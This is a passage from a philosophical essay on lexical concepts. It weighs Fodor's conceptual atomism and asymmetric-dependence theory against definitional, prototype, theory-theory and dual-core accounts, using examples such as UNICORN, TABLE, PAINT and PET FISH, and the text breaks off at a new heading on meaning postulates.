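No unicorn has ever caused anyone to token UNICORN. Fodor's theory can allow for this because laws connect properties, and a law can presumably hold even if nothing has those properties. On this proposal, UNICORN means unicorn because unicorns would cause people to token it if there were any. The actual causes are things like tapestries and storybooks, and the theory requires their effects to depend on a link between unicorns and UNICORN that has never operated. It is hard to know how anyone could check for this dependence.

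The proposal also fails for concepts of individual things. Nineteenth-century astronomers thought that a planet they called Vulcan orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury. There is no such planet, and laws connect properties, not individuals, so no law can connect Vulcan with the concept VULCAN.

Alternatively, these concepts could be complex. UNICORN would consist of HORSE, HORN and the relation between them, and the world contains both horses and horns. Fodor can accept a few lexical concepts with parts. But a child might have met both zebras and unicorns only in picture books and not know which of them are real. It would be strange if her concept ZEBRA were a single symbol and her concept UNICORN were a compound, since the difference between zebras and unicorns is in the world and not in her mind. If both concepts are simple, UNICORN again has to be explained by a law that has never operated.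 If both are complex, then so, probably, are her concepts of many other things she knows only from books.

Causal theorists can also retreat to the claim that their conditions are sufficient for meaning but not necessary, so other concepts can get their meaning in other ways. That is reasonable for addition or negation, which are abstract and cannot cause anything. Unicorns are not abstract, so making an exception for them looks ad hoc. Keil and Wilson hold that people learn many concepts that never lock onto anything in the world, and if they are right, the exception would have to cover all of those concepts too.

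### Whether the dependence explains meaning

The most serious objection to asymmetric dependence is that it may presuppose the meaning it is supposed to explain. On this theory, foxes cause DOG only because dogs do. The obvious explanation is that DOG means dog and people sometimes mistake foxes for dogs, but this uses the meaning of DOG to explain the dependence. Without its meaning, DOG is only a pattern of activity in the brain, and many things, such as a drug or a well-placed electrode, might produce that pattern whether or not dogs did. Their links to DOG would not depend on the dog link, so Fodor's condition would fail for DOG and almost every other concept.

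Fodor separates the question of what meaning is from the question of how minds come to be linked with things. For him, meaning is a matter of which laws hold and which depend on which. An explanation of why those laws hold can mention beliefs, mistakes and trust in experts, because it isn't part of the definition of meaning. This answers the charge that the definition is circular, but it does not show that the laws depend on each other in the way he needs.

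There is some reason to doubt that foxes cause DOG only because dogs do. Suppose every dog woke up tomorrow looking like a sheep. Dogs would no longer cause DOG, at least by sight, but a fox in a dark field would still look the way dogs used to look and would presumably still cause DOG. The problem is that dogs cause DOG only through how they look, sound and smell. If they had just one appearance, Fodor's test would imply that DOG means that appearance and not the animal. Since they have many, no single appearance is essential. But each might go on causing DOG after dogs had lost it, so there may be no one link on which all the others depend.

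The theory also has trouble with things that people can't tell apart. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once could not distinguish them and regarded both as jade. If either had stopped causing JADE, the other would have stopped too. Neither link depends asymmetrically on the other, so the theory correctly does not say that JADE means jadeite. But it cannot say that JADE means jade in general either, because removing the link between jade in general and JADE would remove the other two links, and removing either of those would remove it.

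Margolis instead takes the lack of asymmetry as a sign that JADE applies to both minerals. He is less sure about Putnam's imaginary planet, where a liquid with a different chemical make-up looks and behaves just like water. Most philosophers think that our concept WATER doesn't apply to that liquid. A chemist who knew about both liquids would refuse to call it water, and her refusal would supply the asymmetry. There would be no asymmetry for someone who had never heard of the difference, and Margolis says that he isn't happy with any of the available solutions.

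No causal theory of which causes fix meaning is generally accepted yet. Atomists and defenders of definitions both need such a theory for their primitive concepts, but a defender of definitions who lacks one for UNICORN can analyse it into concepts for which she has one. An atomist cannot do this very often without giving up atomism.

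## What the failure of definitions shows

Analysing concepts into simpler ones helps only if someone can find the analyses. The four conditions proposed earlier for BOTTLE failed because a thin-necked vase met them and a plastic squeeze bottle did not. But one careless attempt proves little. TABLE and BOTTLE are good concepts for a more careful attempt, because everyone knows the objects well and no philosophical doctrine depends on the result.

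### Defining TABLE and BOTTLE

In a passage that Laurence and Margolis quote, Katz breaks the meaning of "chair" into ten features, including FURNITURE, SOMETHING WITH LEGS and SEAT FOR ONE. A similar list for TABLE might begin like this:

FURNITURE + WITH LEGS + WITH A FLAT TOP

A stool meets all three conditions but isn't a table. Legs aren't necessary either, since many café tables stand on a single column and some train tables fold down from the seat in front. The purpose of the top seems to matter more. We could instead define a table as a piece of furniture with a raised, flat top for putting things on. This definition excludes the stool, whose top is for sitting on, and includes the café table, but it also includes shelves.

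People sit at tables but not at shelves, so the next definition might require a top at which people sit or stand. This excludes bedside tables and coffee tables, because nobody sits at them, but includes bar counters and altars. Changing "at" to "at or beside" includes bedside tables again, but also the shelf by the bed.

BOTTLE raises similar problems. To admit the squeeze bottle, we can drop RIGID. To exclude the vase, we can define a bottle as a narrow-necked container for storing liquids and pouring them out. But a decanter also fits this definition, and requiring a cap or stopper doesn't help, because many decanters have stoppers. The definition also excludes pill bottles, which hold no liquid, and arguably some baby bottles, whose necks are almost as wide as their bodies. We could add "and is not a decanter", but this would help only someone who could already tell bottles from decanters.

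These attempts took a few minutes, and a cleverer person with more time might do better. But the trouble did not come from carelessness, since each repair fixed one bad case and created another.

### Games, knowledge and paint

The most famous attempt of this kind is Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of games, published in 1953. He used patience, a card game for one player, to show that not every game involves competition, and a child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it to show that not every game involves winning and losing. He concluded that nothing is common to all games in the way a definition requires. His examples rule out particular conditions, though, and some weak ones survive. Patience and throwing a ball are both activities, for instance, and it's hard to think of a game that isn't.

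Philosophers have worked much harder on KNOWLEDGE. A traditional definition equates knowledge with justified true belief, and in 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to it. Laurence and Margolis give a later one, in which a man named Henry is watching the Wimbledon final on television. He sees McEnroe beat Connors and concludes that McEnroe is this year's champion. But the cameras have broken down, and the channel is showing a recording of last year's final while McEnroe beats Connors again in this year's. Henry's belief is true and he has good reason for it, but few people would say that he knows it. Philosophers have since proposed many further conditions in dozens of papers, but have not agreed on any of them.

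Fodor's example is the verb "paint", which he discussed in a 1981 essay. He allowed himself to use the noun "paint" in the definition, which should have made the task easy. Laurence and Margolis go through his attempt step by step.

| Proposed definition of "x paints y" | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| x covers y with paint | A paint factory explodes and covers the spectators. |
| x is an agent and covers the surface of y with paint | Someone kicks over a bucket and covers her new shoes. |
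| x is an agent and does so intentionally | Michelangelo, covering the Sistine Chapel ceiling, is painting a picture on it and not painting the ceiling. |
| x is an agent and does so intentionally, and covering y with paint is x's primary intention | Michelangelo dips his brush, meaning to cover the tip with paint, but he isn't painting the tip. |

Fodor stopped there. The definition was already far more complicated than the word seemed, and he saw no reason to think the next version would be the last.

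### Definitions that work

Some words do have good definitions. A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. A father is a male parent, and a grandmother is the mother of a parent. The familiar definition of BACHELOR as an unmarried man is less secure. Laurence and Margolis ask whether the Pope is a bachelor, or Robinson Crusoe, or an unmarried man who has lived with his partner for years.

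PRIME NUMBER has a definition because mathematicians stipulated the conditions and people use the term accordingly. A pupil who calls 9 a prime is therefore wrong, but if a proposed definition of "table" implies that shelves are tables, the definition itself is wrong. Legal definitions are stipulated too. A law on deposits might define "bottle" as a sealed drinks container of up to three litres. Shopkeepers would then know which empties to accept, but nobody's ordinary concept of a bottle would change.

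Scientific terms are a mixed case. Laurence and Margolis quote the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who in 1932 defined arthropods as animals with segmented bodies and jointed legs. Some parasitic barnacles lose both their segments and their legs as adults, yet biologists class them as arthropods because of their ancestry. Carnap's conditions described most arthropods well, but biologists abandoned them as they learned more.

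Atomists can set PRIME NUMBER aside because people designed it to have a definition. Kinship terms are harder to set aside, since nobody designed them. Their definitions also pass a test that most proposed definitions fail, which is that cases where the term is doubtful are equally doubtful for the definition. If you are unsure whether a sperm donor is a father, you are probably just as unsure whether he is a male parent. These definitions seem to work partly because a few relations, such as being someone's parent or being married to someone, settle nearly everything about who counts as a father, an aunt or a widow. BACHELOR becomes hard to apply just where marriage stops sorting men neatly, as with popes and unmarried couples.

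No small set of relations determines what counts as a table. An object is a table because of some mixture of shape, height, purpose and custom, and the mixture varies from one table to the next. If most concepts outside mathematics, law and kinship are like this, the successful definitions in those areas give little reason to expect success elsewhere.

### The argument from failure

Atomists take these failures as evidence for their view. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

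1. People have tried to define many lexical concepts, and outside a few special areas their definitions have met counterexamples.
2. So most lexical concepts probably have no definition.
3. If a concept has no definition, then any meaningful parts it has must be of some other kind.
4. No other kind of part can do what the parts of a concept must do.
5. So most lexical concepts have no meaningful parts.

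People often shorten this argument. In *50,000 Innate Concepts?*, the philosopher M. J. Cain, who is sympathetic to Fodor, reports that Fodor infers from repeated failures to define lexical concepts that most of them are indefinable, or "in other words" that most are atoms. But being indefinable is not the same as being an atom, and Fodor needs steps 3 and 4 to get from one to the other.

Inferring from failed attempts that concepts lack definitions is inductive, so it can be reasonable without being conclusive. Fodor thinks nobody should ask for more. He remarks, about a similar failure in the laboratory, that nobody has proved there are no little green men on Mars, but repeated failure to find them has convinced nearly everyone. Rule and Piantadosi (2025) also treat the argument as inductive in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*. Their agreement with Fodor on this point counts for something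 because they are psychologists who reject his conclusion. They grant that the search for convincing definitions "has had little success".

How much the failures prove depends on which concepts people tried to define. Philosophers write about KNOWLEDGE, JUSTICE and BEAUTY because those are difficult, and not about FORTNIGHT, which is easily defined as two weeks, so the record exaggerates how hard concepts are to define. Counting dictionary entries is also misleading, because many of the half a million entries in a large dictionary are technical terms that specialists introduced by definition. The sixty or seventy definable concepts that Fodor concedes are surely too few. But if everyday concepts such as TABLE, BOTTLE and PAINT resist definition, the induction from past failures still covers most of what people think about on an ordinary day.

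Or the definitions may exist but be hard to find, an explanation the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions alongside the absence of definitions. Grammar offers a precedent for this. English speakers notice immediately that "the cat sleep the on mat" is wrong, though few could state the rules it breaks, and linguists have yet to write a complete grammar of English. We don't conclude from this that English has no grammar. Perhaps people apply a definition of TABLE in the same way, without being able to put it into words.

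The comparison would be more persuasive if attempts at definition had made similar progress. A rule of grammar that handles a hundred sentences usually handles thousands more, and linguists can build on it while they argue about the exceptions. The successive definitions of TABLE did not improve in this way, but failed on different cases. Attempts to define KNOWLEDGE have done somewhat better, since nearly all the later proposals keep the condition that what a person knows must be true. This is a reason to think that philosophers have found something, even if not a definition.

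### Parts without names

A defender of definitions can say that TABLE has a complete definition in the language of thought, but that English has no words for some of its parts. Counterexamples to English definitions would then not show that TABLE lacks a definition. Jackendoff similarly suggests that few phrases mean exactly the same as a word because some elements of concepts are "nondiscrete" and occur only inside word meanings, not in the meaning made by combining words into a phrase.

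The suggestion has some appeal for BOTTLE. "Narrow-necked" is a crude description of a shape that almost anyone could sketch, so perhaps the concept includes something more like the sketch, which no short phrase could replace. The shape alone would not define BOTTLE, since some vases have it too, but it might be one part of a definition whose other parts concern purpose.

Fodor answers that the word "red" expresses a colour, although colours shade into one another. If a single word can express something continuous, it is not clear why a phrase could not. So even if word meanings contain nondiscrete elements, Jackendoff has not explained why definitions are scarce.

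Jackendoff analyzes "keep" as causing a state that endures over time. Asked whether CAUSE means the same thing in every use of "keep", he replied in a letter that the constant part of the meaning is abstract and that language cannot express it. Fodor objects that an abstract concept could still mean different things in different uses. He adds that if language cannot express the constant part, the words "cause a state that endures over time" were never the definition, and Jackendoff might as well have offered a row of typographical symbols. An atomist could also object that unnameable parts make definitions untestable. If someone offered a shelf or an altar as a counterexample to a definition of TABLE, the defender could always say that it lacked the unnameable part.

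This charge is fair against a part that theorists invoke only when a definition fails, but less fair against one they expect to find in many concepts. Suppose they posited an element that TABLE shares with DESK and SHELF but not with STOOL. Psychologists could look for its effects on memory or on children's mistakes, whether or not English had a word for it. They could also invent a word for it, as scientists do for other things that ordinary language has no word for, and use it to test the definition again.

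So the defender faces an awkward choice. If the unnamed parts recur in many concepts, researchers can name them and look for counterexamples again. If each unnamed part belongs to only one concept, like the distinguishers that Katz and Fodor once proposed, the theory needs almost as many primitives as atomism does. TABLE, for example, would have a part that means, in effect, whatever is special about tables.

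### Conditions that are necessary but not sufficient

A more modest defence is that concepts have partial definitions. Gettier's cases show that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, but they are compatible with the claim that knowledge must be true. KNOWLEDGE might therefore contain TRUE, GAME might contain ACTIVITY, and RED might contain COLOURED. Linguists have similarly proposed that KILL contains CAUSE and DIE.

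Fodor's treatment of PAINT offers some support for this. To deal with the explosion, the spilled bucket and the ceiling, Fodor had to add to the definition an agent, an intended effect and a means to an end. In *The Stuff of Thought* (2007), the psychologist Steven Pinker accepts all of Fodor's counterexamples but argues that these additions are not peculiar to painting, because the same few concepts recur when linguists analyse other verbs. On this reading, the growing definition was a sign that the analysis was working.

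Cain replies that Pinker's analyses are only partial. Pinker puts "pour" and "dribble" in a single class of verbs because in both cases a person lets gravity move the substance, but this doesn't capture how the two differ. You can pour flour but not dribble it, and a dribble breaks up into drops while a pour is a continuous stream. Cain argues that Pinker has not shown that more basic concepts can express all such differences. He adds that Pinker's evidence concerns verbs, and that Pinker gives no reason to think that nouns such as "trombone" can be analyzed the same way.

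The point about nouns seems right. The reply about partial analyses is less useful to an atomist. Cain uses it to defend Fodor's claim that most concepts are unlearned, which he thinks holds as long as some element of each concept can't be analysed. Atomism is the stronger claim that concepts have no meaningful parts, so it is false of PAINT if PAINT contains AGENT and some unanalysable remainder.

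An atomist therefore has to deny that the necessary conditions are parts. Fodor can do so as he does for 2 and PRIME. Perhaps only agents can paint, but people may know this about painting without AGENT being part of their concept of it. He can also question whether the supposed parts are needed. A full definition of TABLE would determine which things are tables. FURNITURE and FLAT TOP don't, so something else must, and if a causal link does, the parts aren't needed for that purpose.

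Partial definitions might still be needed for other purposes, such as explaining why people so readily infer "it is true" from "she knows it". So the failure of full definitions leaves open whether people's concepts contain partial ones, and we need another kind of evidence to find out.

### Vague words and loose talk

Several counterexamples are less decisive than they seem. Most people would say that Michelangelo painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, though Fodor denied it. Laurence and Margolis note that it is odd to say he painted his paintbrush, but that the oddness may not come from the meaning of the verb. The statement may be true but misleading, because a listener would imagine him painting the handle. If neither Michelangelo case is a real counterexample, the simpler definition, on which an agent intentionally covers a surface with paint, is still a candidate.

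Similarly, campers may call an upturned crate "the table" but deny, when packing up, that they own a table. The linguist George Lakoff thinks BACHELOR does have a definition, but that people apply it against a simplified picture of society in which men marry at about the usual age or stay single. People hesitate to call the Pope a bachelor because he doesn't fit this picture, so on Lakoff's account their hesitation doesn't show a fault in the definition.

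Vagueness does not rule out a definition either, provided that the terms that make it up are vague in the same places. For example, "table" may have no exact minimum height, but it could still be defined partly by "raised", which has none either.

Fodor accepts that "bank" has two meanings, because speakers clearly hear two, and that a definition need only capture one of them. But he objects to the practice, common among linguists who analyse verbs, of saying that a definition captures the "core" of a word's meaning and then ignoring the cases it gets wrong. He holds that one expression defines another only if they mean the same, which requires that they apply to the same things.

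That seems too strict for the crate and about right for the shelf. A theorist who blames loose talk needs evidence of it other than the failure of her definition, such as speakers who would withdraw the word on reflection. Campers would probably stop calling the crate a table if they thought about it. But no one needs to reflect to see that an ordinary shelf is not a table, or that Henry doesn't know who won Wimbledon. Even the simpler definition of "paint" has a clear counterexample. A vandal who empties a tin of paint over a car has intentionally covered it with paint, but hasn't painted it.

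Shifting use is awkward for atomists too, because Fodor's theory needs TABLE to be linked to a single property. If "table" picks out different things at a campsite and in a furniture shop, it is not obvious which property that is. Fodor says that "keep" expresses the relation of keeping in both "kept the money" and "kept the crowd happy", and that nothing more informative can be said because the concept is simple. He would presumably say the same of tables. This answer is consistent with his view, but it doesn't help us decide whether the crate is a table.

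### Undefinable but structured

The last gap in the argument is the step from having no definition to having no parts. Pitt says Fodor and colleagues overlook this gap in their 1980 paper by assuming that every word with semantic structure must be definable. He thinks colour words are a counterexample, since nothing one could add to "coloured" would give exactly the meaning of "blue".

By 1998 Fodor had accepted the distinction, and his main argument against other kinds of structure was the one already mentioned against stereotypes. Step 4 therefore depends entirely on a claim about how concepts combine, and the failure of definitions does not support that claim. Rule and Piantadosi reject the step for another reason. They think that a concept that contains no simpler concepts could still consist of simpler computations, and they take no position on how many concepts contain other concepts.

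The shelf, the decanter and the pill bottle are evidence only against strict conditions. If BOTTLE contained a description of typical bottles, with a narrow neck and liquid inside, a pill bottle would be an atypical bottle, not a counterexample.

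## Structure that is not a definition

Psychologists call a description of typical bottles a prototype, a summary of the features that members of a category tend to have. According to prototype theory, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, most lexical concepts have this kind of structure. BIRD might contain FLIES, HAS A BEAK and HATCHES FROM AN EGG, each weighted mainly by how likely a bird is to have it. Anything with enough of the features is a bird, so an ostrich can qualify although it doesn't fly.

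Rosch drew partly on Wittgenstein's remark that games resemble one another as members of a family do. But Wittgenstein did not think that something is a game if it is enough like other games. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, he thought that people impose a definition to suit their purposes when they use a word.

### What typicality shows

The main evidence for prototypes is that people find some members of a category better examples than others. They find apples a better example of fruit than plums, for instance. Fodor, who rejects prototype theory, counts this discovery among the successes of cognitive science. Asked for the first vehicle that comes to mind, people tend to say a car. Typicality also predicts which vehicle word a child will learn first, and it is a better predictor than how often adults use the word. If FRUIT were a list of necessary conditions, apples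 and plums would both meet all of them, and the differences would need some other explanation. Prototype theorists can say that apples have more of the features in FRUIT. They can also explain why people can't decide whether clocks and carpets are furniture, an example from Hampton and Jönsson's *Typicality and Compositionality*. Clocks and carpets have some of the features of typical furniture but perhaps not enough.

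But people also find some odd numbers better examples than others, even though ODD NUMBER has a definition. An odd number is a whole number that 2 doesn't divide exactly. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) found typicality effects for this and similar concepts. People consider 3 a better odd number than 27, and they classify more typical members faster. Since 27 is exactly as odd as 3, the researchers concluded that these effects could not come from a graded concept, so the effects for fruit might not come from one either.

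Larochelle, Richard and Soulières (2000), in *What some effects might not be*, re-examined the classification times. In categories with definitions, the times depended on how strongly people associated an item with its category. Once the researchers controlled for this and for familiarity, typicality had no reliable effect in those categories, but it still had one in natural categories. So the times for apples and plums probably reflect a graded representation of fruit, as prototype theorists had said.

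Armstrong and colleagues' more basic point still holds, because a person can know a definition and also find some examples more typical than others. So an atomist can put what people know about typical fruit in the file on fruit rather than in the concept.

### A dog that looks like a raccoon

Suppose a surgeon alters a dog until it looks just like a typical raccoon. Most people, including children, say that it is still a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that prototypes work best as an account of quick, unreflective judgments. A prototype theorist could add hidden features to DOG, such as having dogs for parents. But a hidden feature that outweighs every visible one starts to look like a necessary condition.

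On a rival account, people reach the answer by reasoning from a simple theory of biology, in which being a dog depends on something inside the animal rather than its looks. Psychologists call this the theory theory, because it holds that concepts relate to one another like the terms of a scientific theory. Its defenders also compare children's development to scientific change. The psychologist Alison Gopnik wrote that asking whether a six-month-old and an eighteen-month-old have the same concept of a lasting object is like asking whether an alchemist and a chemist have the same concept of gold. The evidence for such drastic change is mixed. The change seems plausible when children learn to tell weight from density, or air from nothing, but in several other cases they may only be adding to concepts they had from the start.

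Gopnik's comparison also reveals a problem with the theory. If GOLD gets its content from a whole theory, the alchemist and the chemist have different concepts, so they are not disagreeing about gold. By the same reasoning, two people with different beliefs about dogs would not share DOG. A theory theorist could say that only some beliefs determine a concept's content, but Fodor complains that nobody has said which. An atomist can explain the altered dog without taking on this problem, by treating the belief in a hidden nature as part of what people know about dogs, as Margolis does with cats.

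### Why PET FISH is a problem

Fodor's main objection to prototypes concerns how concepts combine, and he says he thinks concepts must be atoms mostly because they can't be prototypes. Anyone who has PET and FISH, and can combine concepts, can think about pet fish without learning anything else. If concepts were prototypes, the prototype of PET FISH would have to come from the prototypes of PET and FISH. But a goldfish is a typical pet fish and a poor example of both a pet and a fish. Nothing about typical pets or typical fish suggests something small and brightly coloured that lives in a tank.

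Other combinations seem to have no prototype at all. The concept CHAIRS THAT WERE PURCHASED ON A WEDNESDAY is clear, yet these chairs have nothing in common except being chairs and having been bought on a Wednesday. NOT A CAT is similar. A bagel is a fine example of something that isn't a cat, but if bagels were the prototype, things would become more like bagels as they became less like cats. Erasers are nothing like cats, but they are nothing like bagels either. Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The Red Herring and the Pet Fish*, thought it as near to certain as anything in cognitive science that concepts don't have statistical structure.

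To explain how prototypes might combine, the psychologists Edward Smith and Daniel Osherson proposed that people get a prototype for PURPLE APPLE by taking the one for APPLE, replacing RED with PURPLE, and giving colour more weight. Fodor objects that the weight would have to be infinite, because an apple can fail to be red but a purple apple can't fail to be purple. He thinks this certainty comes from the logical form of PURPLE APPLE, not from facts about typical apples. Replacing one feature also isn't generally enough. If the prototype for NURSE includes FEMALE, the one for MALE NURSE will differ from it in more than sex.

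He also has a general explanation for these failures. Brown cows might be dangerous even though neither brown things nor cows usually are, and we couldn't learn this from separate information about brown things and about cows. Only inferences that follow from definitions are certain to carry over to a combined concept, so the argument threatens the view that concepts are theories as well as the view that they are prototypes.

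### Whether prototypes have to combine

Laurence and Margolis, in their review of Fodor's book, reply that he assumes a compound concept must have the same kind of structure as its parts. His own theory doesn't meet this requirement. DOG means dog because of a causal law, but DOG OWNER doesn't need a law of its own, since its content comes from the contents of DOG and OWNER. They ask why a prototype theorist couldn't likewise say that a compound concept doesn't need a prototype of its own.

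I think the best reply to the examples is that prototypes settle only what counts as a pet and what counts as a fish. A goldfish is a poor example of each, but on this view it has enough features of each to count as both, so it is a pet fish. Anything with too few of the features in CAT is not a cat, and a chair bought on a Wednesday needs no prototype beyond the one for chairs. Typicality doesn't combine, but it doesn't need to if the contents do. A prototype theorist who gives this reply still has to show that prototypes draw the boundaries of categories correctly, and the altered dog is a better reason to doubt that than the goldfish is.

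Hampton and Jönsson are more willing to give up strict compositionality. They hold that the content of a complex concept depends on its parts, on how they are combined, and also on general knowledge. In James Hampton's experiments, people said that pet birds live in cages, but they did not say this of pets or of birds. Presumably they remembered pet birds they had seen. People also drop features that conflict, as with pet fish, since pets are warm and cuddly and fish are cold and slimy. To explain how people can have endlessly many new thoughts, Hampton and Jönsson need only rules that can be applied again to their own results, and their rules can be. They never claimed that every concept has a prototype, and they add that even "not a cat" brings typical features to mind in a context, such as a conversation about Christmas presents.

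Their account has the odd consequence that something can be an A that is also a B without being a B. Suppose that an A must have at least two of three features, and a B at least two of three others. Pooling the features gives a list of six, and something with at least four of them would be an A that is also a B. An item with all three A features and one B feature would meet that threshold, but it would not be a B. Hampton found that people judging which activities are sports that are also games sometimes included an activity that they had excluded from one of the two categories. Their ratings of how well an activity fitted each category separately predicted 90 to 95% of the variation in their ratings for the combination.

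This is good evidence about how people sort borderline cases but weaker evidence about what their thoughts mean, because people who notice that they have called chess "a sport that is also a game" but not "a sport" feel that something has gone wrong. Hampton and Jönsson explain this feeling partly by allowing a second way of combining prototypes, which joins them with "and" and leaves each intact. This second way is compositional and close to what Laurence and Margolis recommended.

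The philosopher Jesse Prinz proposes that people can always combine prototypes without outside knowledge but normally use such knowledge when they have it. Del Pinal (2015), in *The Semantic Architecture of the Faculty of Language*, objects that the proposals of Prinz, Hampton and Jönsson, and the philosopher Philip Robbins put no limit on which beliefs may be relevant. If so, a listener might have to search everything she knows to understand "pet fish", and people with different beliefs would have trouble understanding one another.

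On his own account, context first selects from the information stored with each word. "Animal" brings cows and goats to mind in a sentence about milking, but horses and mules in a sentence about riding. Fixed rules then combine the selected information, and general reasoning adds anything further. He cites an experiment in which people read "boiled celery", then a description, and when a tone sounded had to judge whether the description was true. For up to a second and a half, they were less accurate about "is soft", which is true only of boiled celery, than about "is green", which is true of celery generally. By about two seconds the difference had gone.

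The delay suggests that softness comes from knowledge people consult after combining the words, which an atomist could accept too. Del Pinal also relies heavily on the first step. He says that in talk about pets, FISH supplies the features of small ornamental fish. But knowing which fish are suitable as pets seems to be knowledge about pet fish, so he may have moved the problem from the combining rules into the information stored about each word.

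These replies weaken the earlier argument for atomism, which depends on the premise that only a definition could do what the parts of a concept must do. PET FISH shows that typical features don't combine by simple rules, but a concept might still include them along with something else that does combine.

### An atomic core

Many psychologists had already divided concepts in this way. On the dual theory, a concept has a core, which determines what it applies to, and a prototype, which people use to identify things quickly. Only the cores need to combine. This leaves open what a core is, and the obvious candidates come from theories that already faced objections. If the core of BOTTLE is a definition, someone still has to find it, and if it is a theory of bottles, people with different theories have different cores.

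Laurence and Margolis suspect that the best cores are atoms. On their proposal, the core of BOTTLE is a symbol without meaningful parts, which refers to bottles because of its causal connection with them. The symbol is linked to a prototype, which explains how people recognise bottles at a glance, and to a theory, which explains more careful judgments, such as the one about the altered dog. No single structure has to explain everything that definitions were supposed to explain.

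The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf agrees that people need several kinds of structure, but his account has no core. He thinks that the prototype of cats and the theory of cats are separate concepts, CAT1 and CAT2, which people use for different tasks. This makes it hard to explain why both are concepts of cats. They may not apply to the same animals, because a very unusual cat could fit the theory but not the prototype. Some philosophers reply that the two concepts are like two senses of one word, as when "book" means either an object or what is written in it.

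Edouard Machery goes further and recommends that psychologists stop talking about concepts. He argues that members of a scientific category should share many discoverable properties, and that prototypes and theories share too few. His critics answer that this standard would rule out respectable categories in other sciences, and that "concept" may refer to things with a common function. Laurence and Margolis can also answer both men by appealing to an atomic core, which is the same symbol whichever body of information a person is using.

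### What still divides the compromise from Fodor

If the core has no parts, there seems to be little in the compromise that Fodor would reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the prototype and the theory as components of the concept, which sounds like containment. But if they are only linked to the core, a person can think that there is a bottle on the table without using NARROW-NECKED or CONTAINER. Laurence and Margolis introduced the term "inferential model" for this kind of structure. It is consistent with the claim that BOTTLE has no meaningful parts, so the compromise is a version of atomism as defined here.

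Fodor would still refuse to count the linked information as part of the concept. The main argument for including it is that prototypes matter too much in sorting, learning, memory and reasoning for a theory of concepts to leave them out. He could agree that they matter but say they belong in a theory of what people know.

The disagreement would be larger if having the concept BOTTLE required some particular linked information, because the child who had only banged bottles on the floor might then lack the concept. If no particular information is required, the defender of the compromise must still distinguish a concept's structure from collateral information, a distinction Fodor doesn't need. That may be hard, since the mind presumably links both a typical bottle's shape and the price of empty bottles to the same symbol.

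Evidence from language might help distinguish the two views. Del Pinal argues that words such as "typical" and "fake" operate on the prototypes of the nouns they modify, because a fake gun has some features of typical guns but doesn't shoot. He thinks they also operate on the prototypes of phrases, such as "plastic gun" in "fake plastic gun", so he rejects the idea that only cores combine. An atomist can reply that understanding "fake gun" takes knowledge about guns that need not be part of the concept GUN. Better evidence for structure would be that such words can draw on only some of what people know about guns, because Fodor's theory gives no reason to expect that limit.

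## Inferences that seem to hold by meaning

If any of what people know about a thing is part of their concept of it, the most likely candidates are facts that seem to follow from the meaning of the word. Someone who hears that Max is a bachelor can conclude that Max is a man without learning anything else about him. She can't conclude in the same way that he eats standing up, even if she thinks most bachelors do. Philosophers call the step to "Max is a man" an analytic inference, because it seems to hold by meaning alone, and they call "All bachelors are men" an analytic truth. Truths that depend on how the world is, such as "All bachelors are under ten feet tall", are synthetic.

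Logic alone doesn't explain why "Max is a bachelor, so Max is a man" is a good inference. "Max is rich and tall, so Max is tall" is valid because of its form, and it stays valid whatever adjectives replace "rich" and "tall". But if we replace "bachelor" with "dentist" and "man" with "Belgian", we get "Max is a dentist, so Max is a Belgian", which is a bad inference. Something therefore has to connect BACHELOR with MAN.

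### A part or a rule

On the definitional view, the connection is inside the concept:

BACHELOR(x) = MAN(x) and not MARRIED(x)

Anyone who thinks that Max is a bachelor is thinking that he is a man and that he is not married, so she can infer by ordinary logic that he is a man. The idea goes back to Frege, who counted a truth as analytic if replacing its terms with their definitions turned it into a truth of logic.

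On the atomist's account, BACHELOR has no parts, but the thinker also has a rule of a kind that Carnap called a meaning postulate:

For all x, if BACHELOR(x), then MAN(x)

Suppose a thinker believes that Max is a bachelor. The meaning postulate that all bachelors are men, applied to Max, gives "if Max is a bachelor, then Max is a man", so she can conclude that he is a man. A separate postulate, from BACHELOR to not MARRIED, lets her conclude that he is not married. In 1980, Fodor and colleagues proposed handling all such inferences with postulates.

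The two accounts yield the same conclusions, but on the postulate account the thinker uses MAN only when she applies the rule, which she may never do.

Definitions don't remove the need for meaning postulates. If Bob is married to Sue, then Sue is married to Bob, and it is hard to see how this inference could come from dropping part of a definition of MARRIED. Katz's rule that every ARTIFACT is an OBJECT is also, in effect, a meaning postulate.

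### RED and KILL

Colours are a harder case for the definitional view. If "the tomato is red, so it is coloured" depended on a definition, we could write the definition like this, with some independent condition in place of F:

RED(x) = COLOURED(x) and F(x)

Taking MAN out of BACHELOR leaves UNMARRIED, which is a condition in its own right because it also applies to women. But taking COLOURED out of RED seems to leave only RED itself, since nobody has found another condition that distinguishes red things from other coloured things.

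Pitt thinks that colour concepts have parts but no definitions. Following Katz, he gives each of them the part COLOURED and a distinguisher, which has no conceptual content of its own. This explains why red things must be coloured. But only the distinguisher separates red from green, and an atomist can get the same inference from a single postulate. Pitt suggests that animal concepts may be similar, since "equine animal" is no better a definition of "horse" than "rubine colour" is of "red". If he is right, a great many concepts consist of a general category and a distinguisher.

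The step from "John killed Mary" to "Mary died" raises a different problem. Suppose that KILL has this structure:

KILL(x, y) = CAUSE(x, DIE(y))

DIE(y) is part of the concept, but no rule of ordinary logic allows a thinker to detach it. In the definition of BACHELOR, "and" joins the parts, and logic lets us drop either side of an "and". Here DIE(y) comes under CAUSE. The thought that John wanted Mary to die has the same form, WANT(x, DIE(y)), and it doesn't follow that she died. So the definitional view needs a further rule:

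If CAUSE(x, P), then P

The rule might follow from a definition of CAUSE, but Fodor and colleagues doubted that there was one. They concluded that theorists who need postulates for CAUSE and RED might as well use them everywhere and give up definitions. Pitt replies that some inferences may depend on the structure of concepts even if others do not. He adds that a theory of word meaning need not use standard logic, and that Katz and Jackendoff both have their own inference rules. Both points seem right, but accepting them means losing some of the original appeal of definitions, which was the hope of explaining these inferences with logic that everyone already accepted.

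### Do postulates miss anything?

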